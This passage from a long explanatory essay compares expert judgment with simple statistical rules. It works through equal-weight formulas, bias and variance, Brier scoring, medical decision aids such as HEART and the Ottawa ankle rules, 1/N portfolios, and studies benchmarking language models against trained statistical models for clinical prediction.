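| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The first row is Goldberg's study. The random weights were the same for every case and always had the right sign, so a higher test score never counted against a student. On average they did about as well as the models of the judges, and sometimes better. This casts doubt on the idea that bootstrapping works by extracting a judge's sound policy from erratic behavior. Equal weights did better than both the random weights and the models of the judges.

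A small calculation shows why. Take three predictors that correlate 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another. For $m$ standardized predictors with an average intercorrelation of $\bar r$, the equally weighted sum correlates with the outcome at

$$\frac{\sum r_i}{\sqrt{m + m(m-1)\,\bar r}} = \frac{0.4+0.3+0.2}{\sqrt{3 + 6 \times 0.2}} \approx 0.44$$

The best weights are about 0.34, 0.21 and 0.09, so the first predictor should count almost four times as much as the third. But using these weights raises the correlation only to 0.47, because the two sums rank people in much the same order. Getting a sign wrong matters more. If the formula subtracts the third predictor instead of adding it, the correlation falls to 0.31.

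Equal weights do badly if many of the variables are irrelevant. Suppose one predictor correlates 0.5 with the outcome, two others don't correlate with it at all, and none of the three correlate with one another. Their equally weighted sum correlates only 0.29 with the outcome. Something similar may explain the first row of the table, where equal weights on all 11 questionnaire scales gave 0.34 and fitted weights 0.46. Goldberg reports that adding three of the scales and subtracting two others gave 0.44. That formula also weights its variables equally, apart from the signs, but somebody used evidence to choose the scales and their signs.

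The ellipse experiment in the last row addresses a different concern, that adding up cues fails when they interact. Experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, shape and grayness in pairs and adding the products, so the true rule consisted entirely of interactions. A plain sum of the three features still correlated 0.97 with the correct values, while people who had practiced with feedback averaged 0.84. The sum did well because increasing any feature raised the value, whatever the other two were. Adding would work much less well if increasing a cue raised the value in some cases and lowered it in others.

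### Fitted weights and small samples

In three of the four studies with a figure for new cases, equal weights predicted better than weights fitted to data. A fitted formula has two sources of avoidable error. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because the formula has the wrong form or the wrong weights. Variance is the error that arises because a different sample would have produced different weights. The expected squared error of a prediction is

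$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{irreducible noise}$$

Equal weights are biased, since the ideal weights are rarely equal, but they do not vary from sample to sample. Fitted weights have little or no bias if the true relationship is roughly linear, but they vary because they also fit chance patterns in the sample. With few cases, this variance can add more error to predictions than the bias of equal weights does.

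In the example with three predictors, the best weights explain 21.8 percent of the variance in the outcome and equal weights explain 19.3 percent, so the bias from equal weights adds 2.5 percentage points of error. Estimating a weight from $n$ cases adds an error of roughly the unexplained variance divided by $n$, which is 0.78/$n$ here. The fitted formula needs three such estimates, while the equal-weight formula needs only one, to convert its total into a prediction. The two additional estimates add an error of 1.56/$n$, which equals 0.025 when $n$ is a little over 60, or about 20 cases per predictor. With less data than that, equal weights should predict new cases more accurately. Dawes gives a similar rule of thumb, based on simulations, of 15 to 20 cases per predictor.

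The same trade-off can favor even cruder rules. Collins's *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off* describes a rule called Take the Best, which compares two options on the most valid cue and moves to the next only if they tie. To guess which of two schools has more dropouts, it might compare their attendance rates and ignore everything else. Across 20 prediction problems, it matched or beat a regression that used all the cues, because its predictions varied less from sample to sample.

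Researchers disagree about how often equal weights are the better choice. In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, Dana and Dawes (2004) ran large prediction competitions with real and artificial data and concluded that social scientists should nearly always weight predictors equally or by each one's correlation with the outcome. In *Simpler Isn't Better*, Michael Cader Nelson partly repeated this work using only correlations that are plausible in the social sciences, and the simple weights performed quite differently. Nelson recommends fitted weights except in the very rare case where a researcher already knows a lot about how the variables relate. Both studies rely on simulations, so the disagreement is largely about which artificial data resemble real problems.

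The dispute over fitted and equal weights matters less than it seems for someone choosing between a formula and an expert, because both kinds of weights beat the average judge in Dawes's four studies with a figure for new cases. But an organization with thousands of recorded outcomes would lose accuracy by using equal weights instead of fitting weights to those outcomes, as the results for the psychiatric patients show.

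### Scoring by averages

Recht bases his claim that the contest is rigged on a derivation that starts by grouping the cases by their data. Let $x$ stand for everything recorded about a case, $n_x$ for the number of cases with that record, and $q_x$ for the share of them in which the event happened. Cases with identical data must receive the same prediction, $p(x)$. If $S(p, y)$ is the penalty for predicting $p$ when the outcome is $y$, the average penalty over all $N$ cases is

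$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big]$$

Each group has its own term, so one can find the best prediction for each group separately. The only fact about the outcomes in the bracket is the rate $q_x$. The best prediction therefore depends on nothing but that rate and the choice of penalty. If the penalty is 1 for every wrong yes-or-no answer, the best prediction is whichever outcome is more common in the group. For the Brier score, the bracket becomes

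$$q_x(1-p)^2 + (1-q_x)p^2 = q_x(1-q_x) + (p-q_x)^2$$

This is lowest when $p = q_x$. Recht calls the phenomenon "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of metric already determines the best procedure.

The second form of the Brier expression also shows how much inconsistency worsens a score. In a group of people with identical records, 30 percent of whom will reoffend, predicting 0.3 for everyone scores 0.21. A judge who predicts 0.5 for half of them and 0.1 for the rest, with no real basis for the distinction, is right on average but scores 0.25. The 0.04 difference is exactly the variance of the judge's predictions.

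But suppose the judge has a reason for the distinction, such as something an interview revealed that the records omit, and 50 percent of the first half really do reoffend, compared with 10 percent of the second. The same predictions now score 0.17, which beats the best possible score from the records alone. The derivation rules this out only by assuming that people with identical data must get identical predictions, and that assumption did not apply to the many experts who had additional information.

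In practice, a formula has to estimate $q_x$ from past cases. With thousands of similar cases, that estimate is hard to beat. With only four, an experienced person's guess at the rate might be closer than the recorded frequency, and the scoring wouldn't penalize it for being a guess. So the scoring determines the best prediction, but not who will come closest to it. Recht's argument explains why a good estimate of the group's rate is hard to beat. Explaining why experts fail to match it even when they know more also requires taking into account their inconsistency and how poorly they weight the evidence.

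A rare insight improves a judge's average accuracy less than it seems to. Recht retells Meehl's original broken-leg case, in which a table gives Professor Glotz a 90 percent chance of going to the movies on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A judge who notices and predicts 0 avoids a squared-error penalty of 0.81. If such a fact turns up once in 100 cases, the gain is about 0.008 per case. Random variation of nine percentage points in the judge's other predictions is enough to cancel that gain. Yu and Kuncel add that people tend to see decisive warning signs where there are none, which would make the judge's average score worse.

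### Language models as judges

Noise affects language models as well as people. A model can give different answers to the same case, and how much they vary depends on the model, its settings and the question. Anyone relying on an AI adviser for a particular prediction therefore has to measure the variation for that prediction.

Fixing the random draw removes only part of this noise. Two parolees with the same record may still get different forecasts because one officer wrote "unemployed" and the other wrote "between jobs". These differences lower $R_s$ in the lens model, just as a clinician's bad days do.

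Averaging is a more promising remedy. Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, and the averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for a typical psychologist. This was better than replacing each psychologist with a model, and a model of the averaged ratings did no better than the ratings themselves. Having 29 psychologists rate every patient is hardly practical, but an AI adviser can easily answer the same question many times. If the answers vary independently, averaging ten of them cuts the variance to a tenth. In the reoffending example, the penalty for noise would fall from 0.04 to 0.004.

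However, repeated answers from one model are less useful than the opinions of 29 psychologists, who had different misconceptions, some of which canceled out. The model's answers all come from the same training, so if it gives too much weight to a prisoner's remorse, the average of ten answers will too. Repeating the same prompt also preserves any effect of its wording, so the repetitions need to vary the phrasing and the order of the facts.

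Dawes's results suggest that an AI adviser could also help where no fitted formula exists. To build an equal-weight rule, someone has to choose relevant variables and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. A model trained on a large body of professional literature may be able to do both. A person or a program can then add up the points the same way for every case, although someone still has to check the rule against outcomes.

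Recht's derivation applies to any predictor, human or machine. A language model that sees only the formula's inputs cannot beat the true rate for each group, however well it reasons. It can still beat a formula whose rates were estimated from too few cases or from a population that has since changed. It can also do better by using information the formula lacks, such as a letter in a parolee's file promising him a steady job. This improves its average score only if the accuracy it gains from such details exceeds the accuracy it loses to noise in its free-form judgment of all the other cases.

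## Simple rules in medicine and investing

Doctors and investors have rules simple enough to work out by hand. In emergency medicine, researchers have compared several of these rules with doctors who saw the same patients, and the rules did less well than formulas did in psychology. In investing, an even simpler rule has performed well compared with complex mathematical models.

### Scoring a patient with chest pain

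About 20 percent of patients who come to an emergency department with chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a threatened one. Doctors do not want to send these patients home, but keeping all the others for tests is expensive and hard on them. The HEART score gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five elements, whose initials make up its name. *The impact of the HEART risk score in the early assessment* (Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) lists the points shown here. The last column scores an invented patient, a 58-year-old woman who smokes and has high blood pressure.

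| Element | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious or not at all | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious | 1 |
| Electrocardiogram | Normal | Nonspecific changes | Clear signs of poor blood supply | 0 |
| Age | 45 or under | 46 to 64 | 65 or over | 1 |
| Risk factors | None | One or two | Three or more, or known artery disease | 1 |
| Troponin (a protein from damaged heart muscle) | Normal | Up to three times the limit | Three times the limit or more | 0 |

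Her total is 3. In a Dutch study of 2,388 patients, 1.7 percent of those with 0 to 3 points had a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack or death, within six weeks. The rate was 16.6 percent for 4 to 6 points and 50.1 percent for 7 or more. The recommendation is therefore to reassure her and send her home.

If she mentions that heart disease runs in her family, she has three risk factors instead of two, which raises her score to 4 points and changes the recommendation to observation in the hospital. The recommendation would also change if another doctor found her account of the pain highly suspicious, so the score depends partly on holistic judgment. The tenfold difference in risk is between the average for patients with 0 to 3 points and the average for those with 4 to 6, so a single point does not raise her own risk tenfold.

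*Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain* (Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues, 2017) reports that the score's developers relied on clinical experience alone. They did not fit the points to outcomes, so the score resembles Dawes's improper models. Only the event rates for each range of total scores are actuarial.

The 2017 paper reports a trial in nine Dutch hospitals. All began with usual care, and every six weeks another randomly chosen hospital began calculating the score for each patient. Among 3,648 patients, 18.9 percent had a major cardiac event within six weeks when doctors used the score and 22.2 percent under usual care. Adjusting for hospital and period reduced the difference to 1.3 percentage points. The score was safe by the trial's standard, which allowed an increase of up to 3 percentage points, but it hardly changed how many patients went home early.

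Doctors departed from the recommendation for 291 of the 715 low-scoring patients (41 percent), mostly by observing them for longer or repeating the troponin test. They gave no reason in 55 percent of these cases and cited intuition in 24 percent. Their caution may have had some basis, since 7 of the 67 low-scoring patients they admitted (10 percent) had too little blood reaching the heart, whereas only 2 percent of all low-scoring patients had a major cardiac event. But results from further tests may have prompted some of the admissions, so the figures do not isolate the value of intuition.

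People can make mistakes even when adding up a five-item score. One low-scoring patient died four weeks after the visit. The recorded total was 3, but it should have been 4, because the patient was over 65 and had previously had a stroke.

### A tree with three questions

HEART adds up its points, so a reassuring answer on one element can offset a worrying one on another. A fast-and-frugal tree does not allow this, because it consists of a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision.

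The best-known example came from a rural hospital in Michigan, where doctors sent about 90 percent of patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit, though only a quarter of those admitted had had one. The problem was widespread. More than half of the patients US hospitals admitted with chest pain turned out to have no acute shortage of blood to the heart, according to Hagen's *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* (1997).

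Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, report on a trial of the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a chart of some 50 probabilities based on a statistical formula. Researchers gave doctors the chart on cards and took it away in alternate weeks, to see whether decisions improved when the doctors had it. The trial failed because the doctors' decisions had unexpectedly improved after the researchers explained the instrument, before anyone used it in the trial. Perhaps the doctors had mainly needed to learn which facts mattered.

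Green and Mehr then reduced the decision to three questions:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, the part of the trace most closely associated with a heart attack? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, the patient goes to an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any one of several other warning signs, such as a previous heart attack? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit, and otherwise to an ordinary bed.

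The invented patient has chest pain but a normal electrocardiogram, and no previous heart attack or other sign on the list. If her doctors admitted her, she would go to an ordinary bed. A patient with an ST change would go to the coronary care unit on the first question alone, even if he were young and otherwise healthy.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who popularized the tree, reports that it missed fewer heart attacks than the doctors did and sent fewer patients to the unit unnecessarily. It also did better than the 50-probability chart, though it used only three questions. But these results come from a small number of patients at a 100-bed hospital.

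### The Ottawa ankle rules

Much more evidence supports the Ottawa ankle rules, which help doctors decide whether an injured ankle or foot needs an X-ray. The doctor presses on specific points, including the tip and back edge of the bony knobs on either side of the ankle, and asks the patient to walk four steps. If none of the points is tender and the patient can walk, the doctor can skip the X-ray.

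Walling's *Ottawa Rules Simplify the Management of Ankle Injuries* summarizes a 2003 review of 27 studies with 15,581 patients. The rules' sensitivity (the share of fractures they flag) was at least 97 percent, and following them could reduce X-rays by 30 to 40 percent. For children, *Accuracy of Ottawa Ankle Rules to exclude fractures* combines 12 studies with 671 fractures among 3,130 patients. Sensitivity was 98.5 percent, and the average reduction in X-rays was about 25 percent, with a range of 5 to 44 percent.

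The rules are useful mainly for ruling out fractures. Most patients they flag have no fracture, because the designers accepted many unnecessary X-rays to avoid missing broken bones. The rules can still reduce X-rays considerably where doctors would otherwise order them for almost everyone. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) cites a randomized trial in French hospitals in which doctors X-rayed 79 percent of patients when they applied the rules and 99.6 percent when they did not.

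### Decision aids compared with doctors

Few medical rules have been compared directly with the judgment of the doctors they are supposed to help. *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment* (Schriger, Elder and Cooper, 2017) reviewed 18 years of a leading emergency medicine journal and found 171 articles that evaluated a decision aid, which could be anything from a single laboratory test to a score with many items. Of the 131 articles based on newly collected data, only 15 compared the aid with doctors' unaided judgment. Including six comparisons published elsewhere, the aid was superior in two of 21.

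According to ACEP Now's *Published Clinical Decision Aids May Lack Validation* (2018), the decision aid was clearly better in two of the 21 comparisons and clearly worse in six, with no clear difference in the other 13. The two aids that did better were the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a scan after a neck injury, and a neural network that predicted outcomes for patients with chest pain.

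Sanders and colleagues searched more widely and included only studies in which the rule and the doctors assessed the same patients. They found 46 comparisons in 31 studies, covering 13 conditions. For each comparison they asked how many patients each method cleared, meaning that it classed them as not having the disease, and what share of the cleared patients had the disease after all. A good method clears many patients and misses few diagnoses. Sanders and colleagues report their results in several groups, which combine into this table:

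| | Rule cleared more patients | Similar number | Rule cleared fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule missed fewer diagnoses | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Similar misses | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Rule missed more diagnoses | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The rules won 9 comparisons, lost 16 and tied 17, where a win means doing better on one measure and no worse on the other. No rule did better on both measures. In the remaining four comparisons, one method missed fewer diagnoses and the other cleared more patients.

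"Similar" here means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and some studies were too small to detect an important difference. In one tuberculosis study, for example, only 11 of 119 patients had the disease.

HEART did slightly better than this general record suggests. Boggs's *HEART score and clinical gestalt do just as well diagnosing ACS* describes a Dutch study of 255 patients, 75 of whom had an acute coronary syndrome. About 6 percent of patients with low scores had the syndrome, compared with about 13 percent of those whom doctors considered low-risk, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The score and the doctors' judgments often differed for individual patients, and one of the researchers suggested combining them.

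### Why medical rules look weaker

In psychology, Grove and colleagues scored each study's result on a single scale of accuracy. Sanders and colleagues looked at two kinds of error separately, so whether a rule appears to outperform judgment depends partly on where its designers set the cut-off. In one study of 8,138 patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, the PERC rule cleared 24 percent of patients, and 1.3 percent of those had a clot. Doctors cleared 67 percent, and 3.0 percent of those had one. The rule was safer, but the doctors avoided more tests, the same kind of trade-off as between Burgess's two parole cut-offs.

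Changing the cut-off can nearly eliminate such differences. In another study of lung clots, the Wells score cleared 54 percent of patients at a strict cut-off, and 4.0 percent of those cleared had a clot. At a looser cut-off, it cleared 74 percent, of whom 5.5 percent had a clot. This was close to the result for doctors, who cleared 73 percent, of whom 6.3 percent had a clot.

The doctors in these studies also had more help than experts in psychology studies usually have. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, they recorded their findings on a structured form before giving their judgment, and the form may have included the rule's own items. In five others, they could see the rule's result. Only eight compared a rule with judgment made without either kind of help. A form can remind a doctor to check everything relevant, which may provide part of a rule's benefit even if no one adds up points.

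The rules faced a stricter test than in some of the older psychological studies, which did not test their formulas on new people. Sanders and colleagues accepted a rule only if its developers had used statistical analysis and the comparison used a different population from the one used to develop it. The doctors' task may also have suited judgment better. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and often learns within hours whether a bone was broken, while a parole board may wait years to learn whether it was right.

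*Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (Morgenstern, 2023) offers another explanation. Developers often begin by asking experienced doctors which facts matter, then keep only the most useful ones. Morgenstern argues that the resulting rule will almost by definition be worse than doctors' judgment, since it contains only part of what they already consider. But this does not follow, because Goldberg's formulas were also simplified versions of experts' own policies, and most of them beat the experts. A medical rule does worse than doctors only if leaving out facts reduces accuracy more than consistency improves it.

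Morgenstern's point about easy cases is stronger. A 20-year-old with a bruised chest after a fall counts as a success for HEART if the score is low, even though no doctor needed help with him. In a study of a rule for patients who had fainted, sensitivity was 89 percent overall but 69 percent excluding patients whose serious problems had already appeared during their first visit.

Published AUROCs are also hard to compare because the studies included different mixes of patients. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* describes a study of 840 patients in which clinicians' judgment reached only 0.64 for acute coronary syndrome. However, the researchers had excluded the easiest cases, which were patients with clear signs on the electrocardiogram and those whom the doctor thought needed admission. HEART reached 0.81 in the Dutch study of 255 patients and 0.956 in a Portuguese study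 of 480 patients by Martins, Amado and colleagues (2026), *Predictive Performance of the HEART Score for Acute Coronary Syndrome*. The Portuguese result concerns a narrower outcome, acute coronary syndrome with a badly narrowed artery. Nearly all of the patients with that outcome had a type of heart attack that doctors diagnose partly from troponin, which also earns points on the HEART score. These results therefore don't show that HEART outperforms doctors by the full gap between 0.64 and 0.956.

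In a study of 647 ankle injuries, doctors judged whether each patient needed an X-ray, knowing that every patient would get one anyway. They would have skipped the X-ray for 62 percent of patients, while the Ottawa rules would have skipped it for only 24 percent. Both would have missed almost no fractures, so the doctors appear to have done much better. But in the French trial, where doctors had to act on their decisions, those without the rules X-rayed nearly everyone. Doctors may be able to tell that an ankle is probably not broken and still be unwilling to rely on that judgment. If so, the main benefit of the rules is to give them permission to skip the X-ray.

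Other weaknesses in the studies favored the rules. Researchers often calculated a rule's result afterward from the records, and it was unclear whether they already knew the diagnosis when they did so. Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of the 31 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two of four areas.

The effect of a rule in practice depends on what doctors would do without it. Morgenstern gives the example of PECARN, a rule for deciding which children with head injuries need a CT scan. In one setting where doctors scanned 21 percent of these children, introducing the rule reduced the share to 15 percent. In an Italian study where doctors scanned 7.3 percent before the rule, the share rose to 8.4 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. Randomized trials are the best way to measure such effects. *Systematic review of the effects of care* (Sanders, Rathbone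 and colleagues, 2017) found 27 of them, but most had a high or uncertain risk of bias on several counts.

An adviser that assumed simple rules do as well in emergency medicine as in psychology would therefore overrate them. The evidence in emergency medicine supports particular rules for particular decisions, such as the Ottawa rules where doctors X-ray almost every injured ankle.

### Equal shares and optimized portfolios

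An investor dividing money among several assets faces much the same problem as a psychologist weighting several test scores. The 1/N rule gives each of N assets an equal share, so someone with five funds puts a fifth of the money into each. The rule ignores everything about the assets, including how they have performed.

The standard alternative is mean-variance optimization, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. It uses each asset's expected return, its volatility (how much its returns vary) and its correlation with every other asset to find the best balance of return and risk. If all these numbers are right, no other portfolio does better. But the investor has to estimate them, which takes 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50.

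Errors in these estimates can do a lot of damage. Take two funds that are in fact equally good. Each has an expected return 6 percentage points a year above that of cash and a volatility of 20 percent, and their returns have a correlation of 0.8. Over ten years, luck alone could easily make one fund's average 8 points and the other's 4. For two assets with equal volatility, estimated returns $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the optimal weights are in the ratio

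$$w_1 : w_2 = (\mu_1 - \rho\mu_2) : (\mu_2 - \rho\mu_1) = (8 - 3.2) : (4 - 6.4) = 2 : -1$$

The optimizer therefore puts 200 percent of the investor's money into the lucky fund and pays for this by selling borrowed shares of the other fund, known as selling short. The expected return is still 6 points, but the portfolio's volatility is about 27 percent, compared with 19 percent for an equal split. The Sharpe ratio, which is the return above cash divided by volatility, is 0.22, compared with 0.32 for the equal split. Without short sales, the investor would hold only the lucky fund and have a Sharpe ratio of 0.30, still slightly below that of the equal split.

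Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 1/N against 14 optimizing models in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), many of which included adjustments to reduce estimation error. They used seven sets of historical returns, estimating each model from earlier data and measuring how its portfolio performed afterward. None of the models was consistently better than 1/N on the Sharpe ratio, a related measure of risk-adjusted return, or the amount of trading required.

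They also calculated how much data optimization would need to beat 1/N under conditions resembling the US stock market. It would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. These figures depend on the assumptions in their simulations, but investors would have far too little data even if they needed only a fifth as much.

Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the estimates were at fault. The earlier study had calculated expected returns from short, moving windows of past data. This method can produce a forecast that a risky asset will earn less than cash, which no sensible investor would use. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer histories, or simple but plausible assumptions about returns, optimized portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones.

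The two papers are easier to reconcile than a reader would expect from their titles. Kritzman and colleagues also improved the results by giving less weight to recent returns, but they kept the information about volatility and correlation. Their findings are a good argument against using 1/N in every case, but do not justify optimization that estimates expected returns from a few years of data.

Later researchers have reported other ways to beat 1/N. In 2011, Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou combined it with optimized portfolios to limit the effect of bad estimates. In 2012, Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek adjusted the weights mainly according to volatility, which investors can estimate much more accurately than expected returns. Because researchers can try many methods on the same historical data, some will beat 1/N by luck. The best evidence for any method would be its returns after publication.

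### Index funds and active managers

An index fund also follows a mechanical rule. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 holds about 500 large US companies roughly in proportion to their market value, rather than in equal weights. Active fund managers choose investments themselves, hoping to do better.

S&P Dow Jones Indices regularly compares active funds with the indexes it publishes. In 2024, 65 percent of active funds that invest in large US companies did worse than the S&P 500. Over the 15 years to the end of 2024, about nine in ten did worse. The company earns fees from funds that track its indexes, so it has an interest in the result, but it counts funds that closed during the period, which makes the comparison fairer.

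These figures resemble the results of the clinical studies, but the explanation is different. The economist William Sharpe pointed out in 1991 that all investors together own the whole market, so before costs the average actively managed dollar must earn the same as the average passively managed one. After costs it must earn less, because active management is more expensive. This would be true even if every manager were highly skilled. By contrast, it is arithmetically possible for every psychiatrist to predict more accurately than a parole score.

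Index funds also depend on the judgments they seem to replace, because market prices reflect the views of investors who study companies. The funds benefit from this work without paying for it. So the record supports index funds as a baseline for someone who cannot identify a superior manager in advance, but it does not show that financial judgment is worthless.

### When ignoring information helps

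Gigerenzer argues that ignoring information can make a simple rule more accurate, as well as saving effort. He emphasizes three situations in which this happens: when data are scarce, when conditions are unstable, and when cues largely repeat one another.

A shortage of data favors 1/N for the same reason it favors equal weights in a formula. Ten years of monthly returns provide only 120 observations of each asset, which is too few for reliable estimates, and 1/N doesn't require any estimates.

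Collecting data for longer helps only if conditions stay the same. An investor with 250 years of returns would be learning partly from canal companies and railroads. Medicine is more stable in some respects, since ankles break much as they always have, but its measurements change. Martins and colleagues used a newer, more sensitive troponin test than the one in the original HEART score and had to redefine the points for it.

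A second cue can add little to a prediction when it overlaps with the first. Suppose one cue has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome and another has a correlation of 0.3. If the correlation between the two cues is only 0.2, the best combination has a correlation of 0.46 with the outcome. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the best combination stays at about 0.40. A rule that stops after the first cue then loses very little, and someone who estimates weights for both cues from a small sample may well do worse than the rule.

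These conditions do not explain every successful simple rule. Researchers have studied the Ottawa rules in more than 15,000 patients, which is enough data to fit a more complicated rule. The rules are short because a doctor has to remember them while examining a foot. The 50-probability chart for heart disease is hard to remember, and doctors tended to stop using such tools once the researchers had left. Ease of use matters much less for an AI adviser, which can run a long formula as quickly as a short one, so the case for giving it a simple rule has to rest on accuracy.

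Richer models predict better than simple rules when there are many past cases for each quantity to estimate, when new cases resemble old ones, and when the cues carry separate information or change one another's meaning. One of the two aids that outperformed doctors in the review by Schriger and colleagues was a neural network, though ACEP Now described it as too unwieldy for widespread use. A single problem can also call for both approaches. A portfolio might combine detailed estimates of volatility, which investors can measure fairly well, with the simple assumption that similar assets have equal expected returns.

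If a hospital network had 20 measurements for each of 100,000 patients with chest pain, it would have 5,000 patients per measurement. A model fitted to those records would probably predict cardiac events better than the HEART score, which gives each factor 0, 1 or 2 points. That advantage might not last if the hospitals changed their tests or began to see different patients.

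## How accurate language models are beside statistical baselines

Overriding a rule makes sense only if the adviser's own predictions are accurate enough to improve on it. Experts' predictions usually were not, and a language model's might fail for the same reasons. Researchers test this by giving a language model and a statistical model the same cases and comparing their predictions with the actual outcomes. The statistical model is usually a computer program fitted to a thousand or more past cases, which makes it an actuarial rule like Burgess's parole score, but far too complicated to work out by hand.

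Few of these studies include a short score such as HEART. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) mentions one comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked people by their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease about as well as existing clinical scores. Other researchers found that GPT-4's probabilities for the same task were poorly calibrated.

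### Measurements from hospital records

Language models did poorly in early tests. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,500 patients from each of two hospitals. The models had to predict which patients in Nashville would go home within 24 hours and which emergency patients in Boston would enter intensive care within 24 hours. The statistical baseline used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

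| Predictor | Going home: AUROC | Going home: Brier score | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.384 | 0.52 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.251 | 0.60 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4, shown five similar patients | 0.64 | 0.246 | 0.61 | 0.152 |
| Boosted trees | 0.85 | 0.134 | 0.89 | 0.042 |

The Nashville test favored boosted trees. Fifteen of its inputs came from logs of staff activity in the patients' electronic files, which are hard to interpret from general medical knowledge, and the researchers had picked those 15 because they were the most useful to a boosted-tree model. The Boston test used familiar facts, such as age, vital signs and earlier hospital stays, but GPT-4 did no better there.

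GPT-4 is now several generations old, but *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. It compared 15 large language models, including GPT-5 and China's DeepSeek models, with 11 conventional statistical models and five older language models. One task was to predict, from measurements taken during a hospital stay, whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. The best statistical model, a neural network trained on 8,750 patients, had an AUROC of 0.83, while GPT-5 had 0.66. On a second task, identifying patients who died in the hospital, the best statistical model scored 0.94 and GPT-5 scored 0.81. GPT-4o scored 0.86 on that task when the prompt included examples, but 0.76 without them.

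The result depends on who built the statistical model. An earlier version of the benchmark, *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), also included boosted trees trained on the full data. Their AUROC for identifying deaths was 0.65 to 0.71, well below GPT-4o's. That is surprisingly low, since Brown and colleagues' trees reached 0.89 with data from the same Boston hospital, though on a different task. The benchmark's trees may have been poorly suited to measurements that change from day to day. A language model can therefore beat a trained model that does not suit its data, even when training data are plentiful.

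*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, 2026) found a smaller gap for intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain. Kuo gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, and a boosted-tree model the same 18 facts about each of 435 patients. The boosted-tree model, trained on 1,016 other patients, predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.91. ChatGPT's AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.87 with each of four prompts.

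Trained models also outperform language models outside medicine. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Forced Outage Risk Prediction*, Petridis, Obradovic and Kezunovic (2026) used six years of weather and outage records from central Texas to test how well models predict which periods of 3, 6 or 12 hours will have an unusually large number of outages. About 5 percent of periods did. They scored the predictions on macro-F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed events and has a maximum of 1. With a 3-hour weather forecast, boosted trees scored 0.74 and the best language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.61. At 12 hours the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.67 and 0.63. Logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, stayed within 0.01 of the trees at all three horizons.

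When the inputs are measurements and past cases are plentiful, language models resemble the experts in the older studies, who had the same facts as the formula but usually predicted somewhat less accurately. The gap was 0.29 for GPT-4 in Boston and 0.04 for GPT-5.3, which suggests improvement, but the tasks were too different to show how much. None of these studies tested the strongest models now available.

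### Clinical notes

Language models do best with doctors' and nurses' notes, which record many things that a table of measurements omits. Zhu and colleagues gave them the notes from a patient's first 24 hours in the hospital and asked whether the patient would die there. Without any training on the task, DeepSeek-R1 reached an AUROC of 0.91 and GPT-5 reached 0.90. GatorTron, a smaller medical language model, reached 0.88, even though the researchers had trained it for this task and its original training data included notes from the same database. But the test covered only 200 patients, 20 of whom died, so the 0.03 gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GatorTron could easily be due to chance.

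Language models achieved the benchmark's most impressive figures, an AUROC of up to 0.98, when identifying deaths from discharge summaries. These figures do not measure prediction, because doctors write the summaries after the patient has died or gone home. The researchers, who describe the task as document classification, deleted words such as "deceased", but the rest of a summary can still reveal how the stay ended.

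Predicting readmission from the same summaries is a fairer test, because the person writing the summary does not yet know whether the patient will return. OpenAI's o3-mini-high reached 0.88 and GPT-5 reached 0.86, while GatorTron reached 0.76 in the earlier version by Zhu and colleagues. Both OpenAI models also beat the best statistical model that used measurements, which reached 0.83. Their lead over GatorTron is probably real, given 53 readmissions among the 200 patients, but it was measured at only one hospital.

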